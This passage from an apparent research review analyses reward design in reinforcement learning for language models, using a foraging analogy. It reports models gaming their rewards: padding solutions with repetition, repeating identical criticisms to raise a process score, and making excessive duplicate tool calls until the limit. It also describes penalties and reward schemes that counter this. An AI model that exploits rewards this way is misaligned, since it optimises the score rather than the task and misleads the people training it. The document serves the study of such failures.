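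Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule out gains from length alone. First, a correct solution must always have a higher total advantage than an incorrect one. This holds if λ is less than the average length of correct solutions divided by the length limit, which was about 0.3 in their training. Second, an incorrect solution must gain nothing from a longer correct part, which requires λ to be at most b/A. Since b was about 0.05, they set λ to zero.

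The mathematics results support this choice.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the teacher | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

At λ = 0, the model wrote longer solutions and solved more problems than under GRPO, so longer solutions are not necessarily padded. At λ = 1, solutions became much longer and less accurate.

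The teacher can't be relied on to catch padding because it is instructed to count repetition as a mistake but never to flag a step that is merely unnecessary or verbose. The reward therefore has to discourage varied filler. For the same reason, Han and colleagues treat any solution that reaches the length limit as wrong from the start. Otherwise, a model could earn credit for a long solution that contained no mistake only because it never finished.

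Setting λ to zero has this effect only if b isn't negative. By their formula, if the first mistake comes halfway through on average, b becomes negative when correct solutions are less than half as long as incorrect ones. Tokens before the mistake then get a positive advantage even at λ = 0, although the group overall is still pushed towards shorter solutions.

### Repetition without a reward for each step

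Some models repeat themselves even though the reward doesn't accumulate over steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, criticise them and choose the better one. Part of the reward depended on how closely the criticisms matched a human's.

The researchers first measured recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. This led the model to produce far too many criticisms. The researchers then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match the human's. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its choices got worse.

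The published design caps the process reward for each response, so repeated criticisms are a patch with limited reward. The model more likely found a way to raise its score from the language model that judged similarity. The researchers instructed this judge to check for repeated arguments first, but they don't report how well that worked. A cap on the total reward can't solve this problem if repetition still helps the model reach the cap.

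A reward for length encourages repetition more directly. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave short correct answers more reward than long correct ones, but penalised long wrong answers less than short wrong ones, so that the model would think longer about problems it found hard. With enough training, the model instead lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer new approaches.

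Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points if it is very short and 2 points if it stops just before the length limit. A model that can't solve the problem gains up to 8 points from padding, whatever the padding contains. Padding is therefore a reward-optimal loop for problems beyond the model's ability, and it becomes less attractive as the model learns to solve them. Yeo and colleagues found that the pressure to lengthen answers was strongest when accuracy was low.

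They added a penalty for repeated sequences of words, which shortened the reasoning and improved results. The penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens and gave it a low discount factor, so that it mainly affected the tokens just before the repetition. The reward for correctness needed a high discount factor. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer 2,000 tokens away keeps about 14 percent of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps practically none. When this factor was too low, the model quickly gave up on approaches that didn't lead to an answer at once, and performance got worse.

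### Rewards for using tools

Some training methods reward language models for calling tools such as calculators and search engines. The most detailed evidence of excessive calling comes from a chemistry agent. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. One version of the reward counted only recall, the share of the required calls that the agent made. With this reward, the agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already used. In 97 percent of episodes, it reached the limit without giving an answer.

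Repeating a required call earned nothing more, because the agent could earn reward for it only once, so this behavior only resembles reward farming. Extra calls carried no penalty, and each new one might match a call the agent still needed. The reward also didn't depend on the final answer, so the agent had no reason to stop, like a forager in a nearly empty patch with no food anywhere else.

Replacing recall with F1 penalized extra calls. If a question needs three calls and the agent makes those and fifteen others, its recall is 1 but its F1 is only 0.29. Dariani and colleagues found that agents trained with three F1-based rewards averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and always finished.

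Other designs reward tool calls directly. *SEARL* (2026) describes a reward for every tool call that runs successfully and another for every correctly formatted step. As with a sum of step scores, an agent could collect the call reward again by repeating a call that works. Whether repeating it would be worthwhile depends on the reward for solving the task and the limit on calls.

Bonuses for tool use have increased tool calls more than they have improved answers. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus raised the share of attempts that used an image tool from about 20 percent to 100 percent, but performance improved only marginally. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 points for a correct answer that used a tool. In one model, it increased both helpful and harmful calls. The bonus did not grow with additional calls, so it encouraged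 unnecessary calls but not endless repetition.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises unnecessary calls and gives no bonus for necessary ones. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) does reward useful patterns of work, such as fixing a program and testing it again, but a language model judges whether the agent has followed them. Because an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times, *Lean4AgenticRL* also subtracts a point for steps that match patterns such as consecutive repetition, and never adds one for avoiding them. Like Clip, these penalties can't increase the reward for taking an extra step. Large penalties, however, could make an agent stop before it has done the necessary work.

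Rewards for progress can help without also rewarding repetition. In *TSPO* (2026), the reward for a search depends on when the correct answer first appears in the retrieved text, so finding it again should add nothing. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) rewards each turn by the change in the answer's F1 score, so an agent that makes its answer worse and then repairs it gains nothing overall. Replacing these turn rewards with a reward for the final answer alone lowered performance by about 15 percent on questions that required several linked searches and about 4 percent on simpler ones. This shows that rewarding progress helps, but not that this form of reward prevents repetition.

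### How well the patch model fits

Refill and depletion apply to written solutions with little change. A scorer that gives the same reward for each additional filler step refills the patch immediately, while one that rewards only the first appearance of an answer depletes it. The model also has to decide when to stop, and it can use the text it has already written to track how long it has been in the patch. Gao and colleagues' results fit the prediction that a model will keep writing steps if each one adds to its return.

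Travel time has no clear counterpart. A model can write a final answer after any step, so there is no fixed unrewarded stretch between the filler and the end of the episode. Reaching a correct answer may still take a lot of unrewarded work, but discounting can have the opposite effect from the one it has in foraging. A forager that discounts future rewards heavily should stay longer in its patch, but Yeo and colleagues' model abandoned its current approach sooner when the discount factor was low. Continuing with an approach was the model's equivalent of a long unrewarded trip, so a low discount factor made it less worthwhile.

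The background rate is also missing. Training usually scores each answer separately, and the model doesn't save tokens on one problem to use on the next. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) offers a simpler rule for deciding whether to continue. It defines the value of another unit of reasoning as

E[V(next state) − V(current state)] − κ

where V is the value of the reasoning so far and κ is the cost of the extra computation. As in Charnov's theorem, the solver should stop when the gain from continuing falls to the cost, provided that later steps won't be more useful. But κ is a price set from outside, whereas a forager's cost of time comes from what it could gain in other patches.

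The two would match if a model had to divide a fixed number of tokens among many problems. If another thousand tokens would raise its chance of solving the current problem by 2 percentage points, but its chance of solving a new one by 5, it should move on. *Humans Disengage* proposes an experiment that could supply the gain curves by randomly assigning different token limits to the same model and problem and measuring how often the model answers correctly.
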